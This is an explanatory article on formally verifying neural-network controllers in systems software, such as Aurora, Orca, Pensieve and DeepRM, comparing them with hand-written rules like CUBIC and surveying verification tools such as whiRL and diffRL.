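# Why learned components in performance-critical software are harder to verify than hand-written code

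## Learned components and what it means to verify software

A learned component is a part of a program whose behaviour comes from training a model, usually a small neural network in the systems discussed here. In hand-written code, a person chose the rules and another person can read them. Since the late 2010s, researchers have been putting learned components into performance-critical software, which is software that must be fast or efficient. Neural networks now choose the bitrate of streamed video, assign jobs to machines in a cluster, estimate how many rows a database query will return, and set the rate at which computers send data over the Internet. Verifying such a component means proving that it meets a stated requirement in every situation the requirement covers.

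Setting the sending rate is the job of congestion control, and it will serve as the running example.

### How a sender decides how much to send

Computers send data in packets, and the receiver sends back acknowledgements for those that arrive. The time between sending a packet and getting its acknowledgement is the round-trip time. One link on the path is usually the slowest. When packets reach it faster than it can forward them, they wait in a queue, and this wait is called the queueing delay. Once the queue is full, the link discards packets, which is the main cause of packet loss. The sender has to infer these conditions from the acknowledgements. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* that the sender typically has no explicit information about the link's capacity, the size of the queue or the number of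 other senders.

A controller is a component that repeatedly observes a system and chooses an action that changes what it observes next. Many congestion controllers work by adjusting the congestion window, the amount of unacknowledged data a sender may have in flight. Throughput is roughly the window divided by the round-trip time. Suppose a link forwards 10,000 packets a second and the round-trip time is 50 milliseconds when the queue is empty. A window of 500 packets fills this link exactly, and a window of 250 leaves half its capacity unused. A window of 800 does not increase throughput further, because the extra 300 packets wait in the queue and add 30 milliseconds to every round trip. If the queue holds only 300 packets, any further increase in the window causes packet loss.

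The most common hand-written rule for choosing the window is CUBIC, the default in the Linux, Windows and Apple network stacks according to Xu, Ha and colleagues, in *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, the document that specifies it. CUBIC takes packet loss as its main sign of congestion. When a loss occurs, it stores the current window as W_max and cuts the window to 0.7 of its size, a factor recommended by the Internet's standards body, the IETF. It then lets the window grow again along a cubic curve:

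W(t) = C(t − K)³ + W_max

In this formula, t is the number of seconds since the growth began, C is a constant that sets how aggressive the growth is, and K is the time the curve needs to climb back to W_max, equal to the cube root of (W_max − starting window)/C. With C at its usual value of 0.4, a sender that suffers a loss at 800 packets drops to 560. It climbs back to 765 in four seconds but takes 8.4 seconds to reach 800. The slow growth near 800 keeps the sender close to the last window that nearly filled the path. Past 800, growth speeds up again in case capacity has become free. A growing queue does not slow this climb until the queue overflows or a router marks packets as a warning.

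Anyone with the formula can work out what CUBIC will do after a given loss, but that response may not be the right one. Packets also disappear for reasons unrelated to congestion, such as when a phone moves between base stations, and CUBIC cuts its window anyway. Jay and colleagues found that CUBIC failed to use the available capacity on a 30-megabit link that dropped 1% of packets at random. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that CUBIC's utilisation can be as low as 60–70% on wireless links with varying capacity and on fast, long paths. BBR, a newer hand-written controller, sets its rate from estimates of the slowest link's capacity and the round-trip time without queueing.

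### How a network learns the same job

Reinforcement learning trains a rule, called a policy, by trial and error. At each step, the policy takes in observations and outputs an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

Aurora, a controller built by Jay and colleagues, uses a neural network to set a sender's rate. It divides time into short intervals and computes three statistics for each: how fast latency is rising or falling, the ratio of current latency to the lowest latency seen on the connection, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. The designers used ratios rather than absolute milliseconds so that a policy trained on one link would be more likely to work on another. The neural network takes the statistics from the last few intervals and outputs a single number, a.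 If a is positive, the sender multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025a, and if a is negative, it divides the rate by 1 − 0.025a. An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%. Aurora replaces the hand-written rule altogether, whereas Orca, another learned controller, periodically rescales the window that CUBIC proposes.

The reward is where the designers express what they want:

10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

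with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of packets sent. Ten more packets a second, a tenth of a second less latency and five percentage points less loss are thus each worth 100. Rewards that arrive later also count, weighted by a discount factor between 0 and 1, because a sender that overfills a queue suffers the consequences some intervals afterwards. With the discount factor at 0, so that only the immediate reward mattered, Aurora failed to learn a useful policy.

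Training took place on simulated links with capacities between 1.2 and 6 megabits per second, latencies between 50 and 500 milliseconds, queues of 2 to 2,981 packets and random loss of up to 5%. Other projects train on traces, which record how a link's capacity varied over time and can be replayed in an emulator. Either way, the engineers choose the observations, the reward and the training conditions, but nobody writes down what the sender should do when latency climbs. Training produces that rule, and it can work well. *Fair-Aurora* reports that Aurora achieved 93% utilisation on a link of varying capacity, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC.

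### What the trained rule consists of

A neural network is built from neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A popular choice is ReLU, defined as max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

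Consider a toy controller with two inputs, the latest queueing delay d₁ and the one before it, d₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It has one layer of two neurons and an output that enlarges the window when positive and shrinks it when negative:

- h₁ = ReLU(d₁ + d₂ − 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(2d₁ + d₂ − 1)
- output = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25

For delays of 0.8 and 0.6, the neurons give 0.4 and 1.2, and the output is −0.55, so the window shrinks. For delays of 0.2 and 0.2, both sums are negative, so both neurons give 0, and the output is +0.25, so the window grows. Training means finding the weights and constants. The toy network has nine of them. Aurora has two layers of 32 and 16 neurons before its output, which makes 1,537 weights and constants if its input covers ten intervals. That is tiny by the standards of modern machine learning, but still more than anyone can understand by reading them.

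### Properties, tests and proofs

A property requires that for every input in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that if the queueing delay has been high for the past k steps, the controller must not increase the window. Here X is the set of all observations in which the last k delays were high, and Y is the set of all changes to the window that are zero or negative. In the paper's experiments, a delay was high if it was at least 0.75 on a scale that ends at 1. *C3* also includes the property that the controller must not shrink the window after k steps of low delay.

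Testing tries some members of X. A failed test disproves the property by supplying a counterexample, a specific input on which the property fails. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) notes that testing can expose flaws but cannot establish their absence. With ten intervals of history, Aurora has 30 inputs. Trying every combination of just ten values per input would take 10³⁰ tests and leave the gaps between those values unexamined. A proof covers all of X, even though X contains infinitely many points.

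A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It answers proved, violated or undecided, and the toy controller can produce all three. Suppose the verifier first tries a few inputs in search of a counterexample. If it finds none, it works out the lowest and highest value each neuron can take and combines these into bounds on the output. The property is that the window must not grow when both delays are at or above a threshold:

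| Both delays at least | Bounds the verifier computes | Outputs that really occur | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −1.25 to 0 | −0.75 to −0.5 | proved |
| 0.5 | −1.75 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | undecided |
| 0.2 | −1.75 to 1.25 | −0.75 to 0.25 | violated, for example at (0.2, 0.2) |

The computed bounds are an over-approximation, meaning a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. In the middle row, the upper bound of 0.75 combines the highest value of h₁ with the lowest value of h₂. These can't occur together, because h₁ is highest when both delays are 1 and h₂ is lowest when both are 0.5. The property is true in that row, but the bounds are too loose to show it. When the bounds fit inside Y, as in the top row, the real outputs must fit too, however loose the bounds are. The verifier can then issue a certificate, a machine-checked proof that the component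 satisfies the property on the stated inputs.

A verifier is sound if it never approves a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property. The procedure behind the table is sound but incomplete. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the annual competition for neural network verifiers, uses a similar method. SobolBox, another entrant, estimates the range of outputs from samples, so the true range may be wider, and its developer describes its approvals as high-confidence but unsound. The field considers unsoundness the worse fault, judging by the competition's scoring. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct verdict earns 10 points, an undecided one earns nothing and a wrong one loses 150. Verifiers may have bugs of their own, so the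 competition also includes 100 artificial problems whose answers the organisers already know.

Exact, or complete, methods are hard to scale to deeper networks and larger sets of states, as *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes, while methods that propagate bounds scale better but accept some over-approximation. In practice, verifiers also have a time limit, so even a complete one may return "undecided". In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) gave three verifiers 600 seconds per question on a version of Aurora retrained with ReLU neurons. One property required that tiny changes in the measurements never flip the decision between speeding up and slowing down. When each input could range over 70% of its span, all three verifiers proved this property and two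 related ones. Over the full span, one verifier found counterexamples to all three properties and the other two ran out of time. An undecided result is therefore no evidence that a component is safe, and little evidence that it is unsafe.

A proof also covers only what the property states. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a network with a constant output can pass checks of this kind and still be useless. Likewise, a controller that never changes its window satisfies both the queueing-delay property and its mirror image.

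### Verifying ordinary code

Engineers have several established ways to prove properties of hand-written code. They can write contracts, which state what must be true before and after each function runs, and loop invariants, which state what every pass through a loop must preserve. A tool then checks the code against these statements. In model checking, a tool explores the states a system can reach and looks for a path to a forbidden one. With a proof assistant, a person or an AI system writes a mathematical proof about the program, and a small trusted checker verifies each step.

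Invariants and written proofs usually follow the structure of the code, such as its branches, loops and named variables, and whoever writes them has to know why the code works. Aurora's 1,537 numbers have no such structure. This does not prove that learned components are harder to verify than hand-written ones, because the toy controller was checked without anybody explaining what h₁ was for, and a readable formula such as CUBIC's does not by itself guarantee good behaviour on an unfamiliar link. The remaining questions are whether learned components are harder to verify and, if they are, whether the cause is the learning or the job the component has to do.

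Researchers have given four main answers. The most common is that neural networks are opaque, misbehave on unforeseen inputs, and often fail verification, after which engineers can only retrain them. A rival view is that the networks used in computer systems are small enough, and their inputs meaningful enough, for existing verifiers to prove useful properties or find concrete violations. Others would leave the network unverified and rely on a runtime guard, a simple, readable rule that overrides the network in specified situations. A fourth group would use learning only to discover a good policy, then ship that policy as human-readable code.

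## The case that learned controllers are harder to verify

Yang and colleagues make the most common argument against learned controllers in its fullest form. They posted it in December 2024 alongside C3, a system for training congestion controllers, and published the final version at the EuroSys conference in April 2026, by which time they had renamed the system *Canopy*. The argument makes four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

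- A neural network is opaque, and engineers cannot debug it with conventional software engineering techniques.
- It can behave very badly on inputs that did not occur in training.
- As a result, a controller trained only for good performance can violate important requirements in the worst case, and so fail verification.
- Existing verifiers answer only yes or no. After a "no", engineers can only train a new controller, which "may fail all over again".

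Yang and colleagues contrast this with hand-written controllers such as CUBIC, whose behaviour they call well understood and whose worst-case limits researchers have analysed rigorously. In the 2024 version, they support the argument with measurements of one learned controller, Orca, which they chose because its code was available and its results were reproducible.

### How Orca adjusts CUBIC

Abbasloo, Yen and Chao (2020), who designed Orca, object in *Classic Meets Modern* to replacing hand-written congestion control entirely with a neural network, partly because such designs perform poorly in network conditions they were not trained on. Orca therefore keeps the hand-written algorithm CUBIC, which updates the window as acknowledgements arrive, and adds a neural network that corrects the window at regular intervals.

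At each interval, the network receives the average throughput, the loss rate, the average queueing delay, the number of acknowledgements, the time since the last report and a smoothed round-trip time, together with the same measurements from recent intervals. Its output is a single number, a, between −1 and 1, which rescales the window that CUBIC proposes:

window = 2^(2a) × CUBIC's window

At a = 0, Orca uses CUBIC's window unchanged. An output of 0.5 doubles it and 1 quadruples it, while −0.5 halves it and −1 cuts it to a quarter. Suppose CUBIC proposes 500 packets on the example link from earlier, which is exactly enough to fill the path. Orca can then set any window from 125 to 2,000 packets. A window of 125 would leave three-quarters of the capacity unused. A window of 2,000 would put 1,500 packets in the queue and add 150 milliseconds to every round trip, or cause heavy loss if the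 queue could not hold that many. CUBIC therefore does little to limit the harm from a bad output of the neural network.

The network has two layers of 256 neurons before its output. The connections between those layers have 65,792 weights and constants, more than forty times as many as all of Aurora. The network's reward is throughput, minus a penalty for loss, divided by delay. Any delay up to a set multiple of the minimum counts as the minimum, so a short queue does not lower the reward. In training, each link had a constant capacity between 6 and 192 megabits per second and a queue that could hold twice the data needed to fill the path.

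### Failures on unfamiliar inputs

Yang and colleagues tested Orca on links that behaved differently, using 18 traces they built with sudden, frequent changes in capacity and four from real networks, including recordings of commercial mobile networks.

In one experiment, researchers changed the measured queueing delay by a random amount of up to 5% in either direction before passing it to the neural network. Such errors occur in practice, for example when acknowledgements are late. On one synthetic trace, Orca used most of the available capacity without noise. With noise, it kept the window small even when the measured delay was low, although it had chosen a larger window for a similar input without noise. Across the traces, the noise reduced Orca's utilisation by up to 18%. On some traces it improved Orca's performance, because the random change occasionally led to a better decision.

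Orca also failed without added noise. About 17 seconds into another synthetic trace, delay was low and CUBIC was computing windows of more than 100 packets, which would have filled the spare capacity quickly. Orca repeatedly cut the window to below 50 packets, which requires an output below −0.5, and the sending rate stayed low for a long time. Yang and colleagues report that Orca can also enlarge the window rapidly when it should not, causing persistent delay and loss.

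They blame gaps in the training data. If training had included these inputs, they argue, the learner would have received a poor reward and corrected its behaviour. Training covers a finite number of links, so some inputs will always be unexplored. This is plausible, but they did not trace the failing inputs back to particular gaps. Bad decisions can also have other causes. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with C3 and extends the argument to operating systems, points out that a reward may leave out some bad states and that training seldom finds the best decision for every input. An update to the operating system can also make the training data outdated.

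Two other teams have since tested Orca. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, used the Canopy traces but replaced random noise with an adversary, a second learned program that chose each measurement error to lower Orca's utilisation. The adversary could distort the minimum round-trip time, which Orca uses to judge delay. With errors of up to 5%, average utilisation fell only from 81.4% to 80.5%, although 95th-percentile queueing delay rose from 12.5 to 19 milliseconds. With errors of up to 50%, utilisation fell to 73.7%. Random errors slightly raised it. These results do not contradict those of Yang and colleagues, because the two experiments distorted different measurements. The 18% was also the worst result Yang and colleagues obtained, whereas the drop of 0.9 percentage points is an average over 14 traces. Small measurement errors can evidently hurt Orca badly in particular conditions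 but do little harm in most.

Orca suffered more when the adversary controlled the link's capacity. Its utilisation dropped from 95.6% under random variation to 83.5% on the worst trace, which the adversary had designed to defeat a different controller. A trace designed for Orca reduced utilisation to 85.5% and raised the average queueing delay from 13 to 62 milliseconds. These conditions were harsh, since capacity could range from 1 to 96 megabits per second and change by an average of up to 48 megabits per second at each step.

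The clearest evidence linking failures to the limits of training comes from other learned controllers. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, ran the published models of Orca, Sage and Astraea. Two Astraea senders shared a link fairly at minimum round-trip times from 10 to 140 milliseconds, the range covered in training, but less fairly between 160 and 200 milliseconds. Sage's sending rate oscillated under conditions outside its training range. All the learned controllers in the study coped well with random packet loss but underperformed when capacity and latency changed during a connection. The evidence that learned controllers misbehave on unfamiliar inputs therefore comes from more than one controller and more than one team's traces.

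### How much of Orca's behaviour could be certified

If a controller misbehaves on an input that a property covers, it fails verification, because a single counterexample makes the property false. Yang and colleagues checked how far Orca was from satisfying its requirements by running a verifier at every decision it made on the test traces.

The verifier took the measurements Orca had just received and replaced the recent queueing delays with a range of values. It cut this range into 50 slices and computed bounds on the resulting window for each slice. A slice counted as certified if its bounds met the requirement, and a time step counted as fully certified if all 50 slices did. The second standard is much stricter, since a controller with 49 certified slices at every step would score 98% on slices and zero on steps.

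The verifier certified between 24% and 44% of Orca's slices, depending on the traces and queue length, for the requirement that the window must not grow after a run of high delays. It certified between 14% and 43% for the requirement that the window must not shrink after a run of low delays. The paper compares Orca's fully certified steps with C3's as ratios, which imply that roughly 14–30% of Orca's steps were fully certified for high delays and 10–39% for low delays.

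Orca did worst on robustness, which required that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay change the window by no more than 1%. The verifier could fully certify fewer than 5% of Orca's steps.

Orca may still meet the robustness requirement at some of the other 95% of steps. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are sound but incomplete, so their figures are minimum estimates of how often Orca meets each requirement. Some of the uncertified steps are probably real violations, however, because using 50 narrow slices gives tighter bounds than a single wide range would, and the noise experiment shows that small errors sometimes change Orca's decisions. Yang and colleagues do not count these violations.

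The figures for high and low delays may also include slices that failed because of inputs that Orca would never meet. The verifier varied the queueing delay but kept the other measurements at their recorded values, and it checked both requirements at every step. Even when the real queue was nearly empty, it considered a long run of high delays together with the low smoothed round-trip time recorded at that point. A real link would hardly ever produce that combination. This problem matters much less for robustness, where the delay stayed within 5% of its recorded value.

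The robustness requirement is also severe because keeping the window within 1% allows Orca's output to move by no more than about 0.007 on its scale from −1 to 1. A hand-written rule that set the window in inverse proportion to the measured delay would also fail, since a 5% error in the delay would change the window by about 5%.

Yang and colleagues did not apply their verifier to hand-written controllers, on the grounds that certified performance matters only for learned ones. This leaves a gap in an argument about which kind of controller is harder to verify, because CUBIC, which is hand-written, breaks the rule against growth under high delay by design. In the earlier example, the sender's window climbs back from 560 packets to 800 after a loss, on a link where 500 packets fill the path and 300 fill the queue. The window passes 725 packets in less than three seconds, when the queue is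 three-quarters full. That is the threshold for high delay if a full queue counts as 1 on the delay scale, yet CUBIC keeps enlarging the window for more than five seconds afterward.

Orca's low scores therefore do not show that learning causes violations. Saxena and colleagues concede that hand-written rules in operating systems can break the same requirements. They note that in current systems a program can wait hundreds of milliseconds for a page of memory that is not ready. They say engineers hold learned policies to a stricter standard, much as the public does with driverless cars.

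It is still easier for an engineer to check whether CUBIC meets a requirement than whether Orca does. A few lines of arithmetic show that CUBIC breaks this one, and under what conditions. For Orca, 50 computations at every decision left most steps without a certificate, and the certificates it received apply only to the situations recorded in those traces. This comparison is stronger evidence than the certified shares alone that learned controllers are harder to verify.

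### What ordinary training does to the properties

Yang and colleagues also tracked how well Orca satisfied the two delay requirements as it trained. Their score, from 0 to 1, was the share of the computed output range that met the requirement. Orca's ordinary reward rose, as expected, while this score fell. They infer that Orca was learning to increase its reward in ways that made it satisfy the requirements less.

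The reward may explain this. Because it does not penalize a short queue, a policy can gain throughput by keeping some packets waiting, and this may lead it to enlarge the window when the delay requirement forbids it. But the score can also fall when behaviour has not become worse. When both delays are 0.5 or more, the toy controller described earlier always meets its requirement, but it would score only 0.7 because 70% of its computed range, from −1.75 to 0.75, is at or below zero. Training changes the weights, and larger weights usually produce wider bounds. Orca's falling score could therefore come from more violations, looser bounds or both.

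Under either explanation, more training with the same reward did not bring Orca closer to a certificate. Engineers can't assume that a better-performing controller will be easier to certify.

### What an engineer can do after a failure

Opacity matters most once a controller has failed. With hand-written code, an engineer can look for the rule responsible and change it. Mazilu and colleagues traced a failure of this kind in the third version of BBR. When two BBR senders shared a link with a long queue, one sometimes received far less capacity than the other. By examining individual runs, the researchers found that the second sender was leaving its start-up phase too early. The first sender was already using most of the link, so the second measured a low maximum throughput and calculated its target from that. An engineer could use this diagnosis to revise a specific part of BBR.

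Orca also shared capacity unfairly. On a 100-megabit link whose queue could hold as much data as the path, one of two Orca senders consistently got more than twice as much capacity as the other. The imbalance was smaller when the queue was much shorter or longer. Orca's designers had attributed its fairness to the reward and to the way the underlying hand-written algorithm raises and cuts the window, but these results call that explanation into question. No rule in the network corresponds to BBR's start-up phase, and Mazilu and colleagues warn that although researchers can find patterns in the behaviour of such controllers and suggest plausible explanations, they must be careful about trusting those explanations.

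Saxena and colleagues add that engineers may be unable to reproduce a bad decision, because it can depend on an exact combination of measurements from a constantly changing system. Hand-written controllers that respond to live measurements pose some of the same difficulty. An engineer who has recorded the inputs can replay them through either kind of controller, but only the hand-written one has steps the engineer can read.

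The verifier could still compute bounds on Orca's output despite the network's opacity. The network's size and the shape of its response can make those bounds loose, but that problem is separate from a person's inability to understand the network. So the claim about debugging is well supported, but opacity does not explain Orca's low certified shares.

The last claim, that a failed verification leaves no choice but to train a new controller, is too strong for neural networks in general. Many verifiers return a counterexample when verification fails, and engineers can use it. Yang and colleagues cite Ouroboros, a 2023 system that adds such counterexamples to the training data. They note that its search for counterexamples works only for supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers. Orca learns from rewards, and nobody can supply the right window for every situation.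 Yang and colleagues' own system instead gives the learner a higher reward the closer its computed outputs come to meeting the requirement.

The claim is more convincing as a description of what engineers could do with a reward-trained controller when they had only a yes-or-no verdict. The warning that the next controller may also fail is reasonable in that case. Orca's score on the delay requirements fell while its ordinary reward improved, so there is little reason to expect that repeating the same training will produce a controller that passes.

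## The case that small learned controllers can be verified

Other researchers accept that neural networks are opaque but argue that properties of learned controllers can still be proved. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, note that a neural network consists of a few simple arithmetic operations. This makes its verification decidable, meaning that some procedure will always reach the right verdict, given enough time. Verifying hand-written code is often undecidable, because a program may have loops that repeat an unknown number of times, or pointers through which one part of the program changes data that another part relies on. A feed-forward network, the usual kind in these controllers, has neither. Every input passes once through the same layers, and then the computation stops. This advantage is over code in general, not over every hand-written controller,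 since CUBIC's growth formula has no loops either.

A decidable question can still take too long to answer, because the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Eliyahu and colleagues argued in 2021 that controllers in computer systems suffer less from this problem than other networks, and called them "prime candidates" for formal verification. Aurora receives latency ratios and acknowledgement counts, which experts chose because they matter, so it can use a small network, whereas an image classifier needs a large one to extract anything useful from raw pixels. The systems they listed ranged from 20 neurons in DeepRM, a job scheduler, to about 1,500 in NEO, which plans database queries. Verifiers at the time could handle tens of thousands of neurons at most.

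Meaningful inputs also make requirements easier to state. The requirement "no packet loss, and latency within 1% of the minimum" translates directly into limits on Aurora's inputs, whereas nobody can define a picture of a cat by putting limits on each pixel.

### How whiRL checks a series of decisions

A controller's decision affects what it observes next, so some requirements concern a whole series of decisions. Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool, whiRL, that checks such requirements by bounded model checking, which examines every possible run of a system up to a fixed number of steps, k. The user supplies the trained network and four descriptions:

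- The state space is the set of all inputs the network could receive, given as a lower and an upper limit for each input.
- The initial states are those in which a run may begin. For Aurora, this means all of them, because a congestion controller should cope with any starting point.
- The transition relation lists which states can follow which. Aurora's input is a history of recent measurements, so the next state contains the same history shifted by one place, plus one new measurement.
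- The bad states are those in which the controller breaks the requirement.

whiRL then asks whether there are states x₁ to x_k that satisfy this formula:

initial(x₁) and next(x₁, x₂) and … and next(x_{k−1}, x_k) and (bad(x₁) or … or bad(x_k))

whiRL makes k copies of the network and joins them into one larger network. The first copy receives state x₁, the second receives x₂, and so on, with constraints that tie each state to the previous state and decision. The verifier Marabou then searches for values that satisfy these constraints and lead to a bad state. If none exist, no run of k steps reaches a bad state. Otherwise, Marabou returns the values it found, giving the engineer a step-by-step scenario of the failure.

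A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property allows occasional mistakes but requires the controller to do the right thing eventually. No finite run can directly disprove a liveness property, because the right action might still come later. whiRL therefore searches for a run that returns to an earlier state without taking the right action along the way, since the controller could repeat that loop forever.

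The toy controller from earlier has such a loop. Its state is the pair (d₁, d₂), and after each step the old d₁ becomes the new d₂. Suppose we require the window to grow eventually if the delays stay at or below 0.5. At (0.45, 0.45), the output is −0.1, so the window shrinks. If every later delay is also 0.45, the state never changes and the window shrinks at every step.

This might not happen on a real link, because a smaller window normally shortens the queue, although other senders might keep it full. When the exact transition relation is too complicated to write down, whiRL uses an over-approximation of it. The proofs remain sound, but an engineer must check whether a counterexample could really occur.

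### Verdicts on Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM

Eliyahu and colleagues applied whiRL to Aurora and two other controllers, Pensieve and DeepRM. Pensieve chooses the bitrate of each four-second chunk of streamed video. DeepRM decides which queued job to run next on a cluster with limited processors and memory, or whether to wait.

| Controller | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, do not keep the same rate forever | No violation up to k = 10 |
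| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually speed up | Violated at k = 2 |
| Aurora | Under heavy loss with low latency, slow down at once | Violated at k = 1 |
| Aurora | Under lasting heavy loss with low latency, eventually slow down | No violation up to k = 8; no answer for k = 9 or 10 |
| Pensieve | If downloads are fast, do not stay at the lowest resolution | Violated for every k from 2 to 8 |
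| Pensieve | If downloads are slow and little video is buffered, do not stay above the lowest resolution | No violation for k from 2 to 8 |
| DeepRM | If the cluster is half free and five small jobs are waiting, run one | Accounts conflict |
| DeepRM | If the cluster is empty and one large job is waiting, run it | Accounts conflict |
| DeepRM | If the cluster is full and five small jobs are waiting, wait | Violated at k = 1 |
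| DeepRM | If the cluster is full and five large jobs are waiting, wait | Violated at k = 1 |

For Aurora, excellent conditions meant no loss and a steady latency within 1% of the minimum. Heavy loss meant sending at least two packets for every one that arrived. In the counterexample to the requirement that Aurora speed up in excellent conditions, it kept cutting its rate on a clear link until it reached the lowest rate allowed, and stayed there. This scenario looks realistic, because a link does not become congested when its only sender slows down. Under heavy loss, Aurora sometimes kept its rate unchanged when it should have cut it, but whiRL found no loop within eight steps in which Aurora never cut its rate. The search took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6, and hours for k = 7 and 8. For k = 9 and 10, it had not finished after 24 hours.

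The counterexamples for Pensieve were short videos of 12 to 36 seconds. After the first chunk, Pensieve requested every chunk at the lowest resolution, even though each one had arrived faster than it took to play. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect the reward, which penalizes pauses in playback so heavily that it discourages high bitrates more than it encourages the use of spare capacity. Their checks during training support this explanation. The requirements that the finished Aurora satisfied already held after the first of seven training episodes, while the other two failed throughout, so more of the same training would probably not have helped.

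The published accounts of DeepRM conflict. In 2019, Kazak and colleagues found that only the requirement about a single large job held. Eliyahu and colleagues report that the requirement about five small jobs held, but their explanation describes the single large job. Amir, Schapira and Katz then proved, in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that when the queue contains five identical jobs, the network always prefers running job 2 to waiting, however busy the cluster is. The requirement about five small jobs therefore holds in the network they checked, but only because of a fixed bias towards job 2. Because of the same bias, the network never waits when it should in the two full-cluster situations. The original counterexamples looked like isolated mistakes, but the proof showed that the network always behaves this way. An order to run a job on a full cluster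 may do no harm in practice, since some of these systems have hand-written checks that override the network.

The networks that Eliyahu and colleagues checked were also modified versions of the originals, and the results apply only to those versions. Aurora's neurons used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function that Marabou could not handle, so the researchers replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network. The retrained network earned similar rewards. Pensieve and DeepRM normally assign a probability to each action, but the tested versions were deterministic.

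*Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, by Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, proves properties of Pensieve with another method, mixed-integer programming. This method represents the network as linear equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU neuron is active. The team encoded a Pensieve network with about 110,000 weights and constants and settled most of their questions within 20 seconds, although a few reached the time limit. Other researchers had noticed in a limited set of traces that Pensieve hardly ever chose certain bitrates. Dethise and colleagues proved that 1,200 kilobits per second is never its top choice when the last four throughput measurements were exactly 1,200, whatever the other inputs are. Pensieve still selects this bitrate occasionally, but only because it chooses at random according to the probabilities the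 network outputs. Checking a deterministic version can therefore miss some of the original's behavior.

They also measured how much the inputs had to change before Pensieve chose a different bitrate. The smallest such change was 4.2% of each input's range in a situation where several bitrates scored similarly, and 8.1% in one where the choice was more clear-cut.

### Proofs without a step limit

A congestion controller may make thousands of decisions on one connection, so finding no violations within ten steps is weak assurance. Amir and colleagues, two of whom had worked on whiRL, concede that the original tool could find violations but could prove little of practical significance without strong assumptions, such as that a run ends after a few steps. Their new version, whiRL 2.0, adds k-induction.

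For a liveness property, whiRL 2.0 checks whether the controller could fail to take the right action k times in a row, starting from any state, including states that no real run would reach. If this is impossible, every run of any length must contain the right action at least once in any k steps. Otherwise, the result may be a false alarm that starts from an unreachable state, so the tool tries a larger k. Proving that Aurora eventually speeds up in excellent conditions took a few seconds with k = 2. Proving that it eventually slows down under lasting heavy loss required k = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

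The proof about speeding up contradicts the earlier counterexample. A loop in which Aurora never speeds up would contain arbitrarily long series of failures, which the proof rules out. The two results cannot both be true of the same network and the same requirement, and Amir and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps the two papers checked networks with different weights. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards, and the copies failed in different situations. Some failed to slow down, but only when the highest recent ratio of packets sent to packets received was at least twice the lowest. Others failed once the ratios passed an absolute limit. A certificate for one trained network therefore does not carry over to another, even if the two perform equally well in training.

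whiRL 2.0 found these limits by binary search, repeatedly halving the range of ratios and asking the verifier about the remaining part. Each search took seconds. This gives an engineer a readable statement about when the controller will slow down, even though the weights themselves remain unreadable.

The tool was less successful with Pensieve. Amir and colleagues proved that Pensieve does not choose the highest resolution when the buffer holds four seconds of video and downloads are slow. This is a weaker requirement than the original one about the lowest resolution. They assumed that the last eight chunks had taken equally long to download, and checked download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. These checks took about 20 minutes.

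### Comparing decisions across a range of inputs

whiRL's requirements describe extreme situations in which an expert knows the right action. Zangooei and colleagues call these point properties and object that they leave most of the input space unexamined. The label is slightly unfair, since whiRL allowed small ranges and Dethise and colleagues left many inputs free in their proof about 1,200 kilobits per second. But it identifies a real difficulty. For most inputs, nobody knows what the best action is, so nobody can write down the right answer for the verifier to check.

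Zangooei and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing two decisions of the same controller. Their tool, diffRL, checks what they call symbolic properties, which have this form:

for every input x in X and every allowed change s: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

Here π(x) is the action the controller chooses for input x, f measures how the two actions differ, and d is the largest difference allowed. A robustness property allows small changes to all the inputs in either direction and limits how much the action can change. A monotonicity property changes only selected inputs, in one direction, and limits how far the action can move in the wrong direction. For example, if the measured throughput rises and nothing else changes, Pensieve should not pick a much lower bitrate. An engineer can state this property without knowing the right bitrate for any particular input.

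To check such a property, diffRL uses two copies of the network, one receiving x and the other x + s. Pensieve's network scores each of its six bitrates and picks the highest-scoring one. This last step is hard to verify when x can vary, because any bitrate might score highest. So diffRL lists every pair of choices that would break the property and sends the verifier a separate query for each. For example, one query checks whether any input could make the first copy choose the highest bitrate and the second copy the lowest. The property holds exactly when no query can be satisfied.

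Zangooei and colleagues counted only drops of three or more bitrate levels as violations, which left six pairs to check for each monotonicity property. This threshold is lenient because Pensieve could respond to a higher throughput measurement by cutting the bitrate from 4,300 to 1,850 kilobits per second and still pass.

### How far the newer proofs reach

Zangooei and colleagues varied how much of each input's range a query covered. For Pensieve, they could settle most queries over the middle 60% to 80% of every range. As they approached the full range, more queries remained undecided, although they still found some proofs and some counterexamples.

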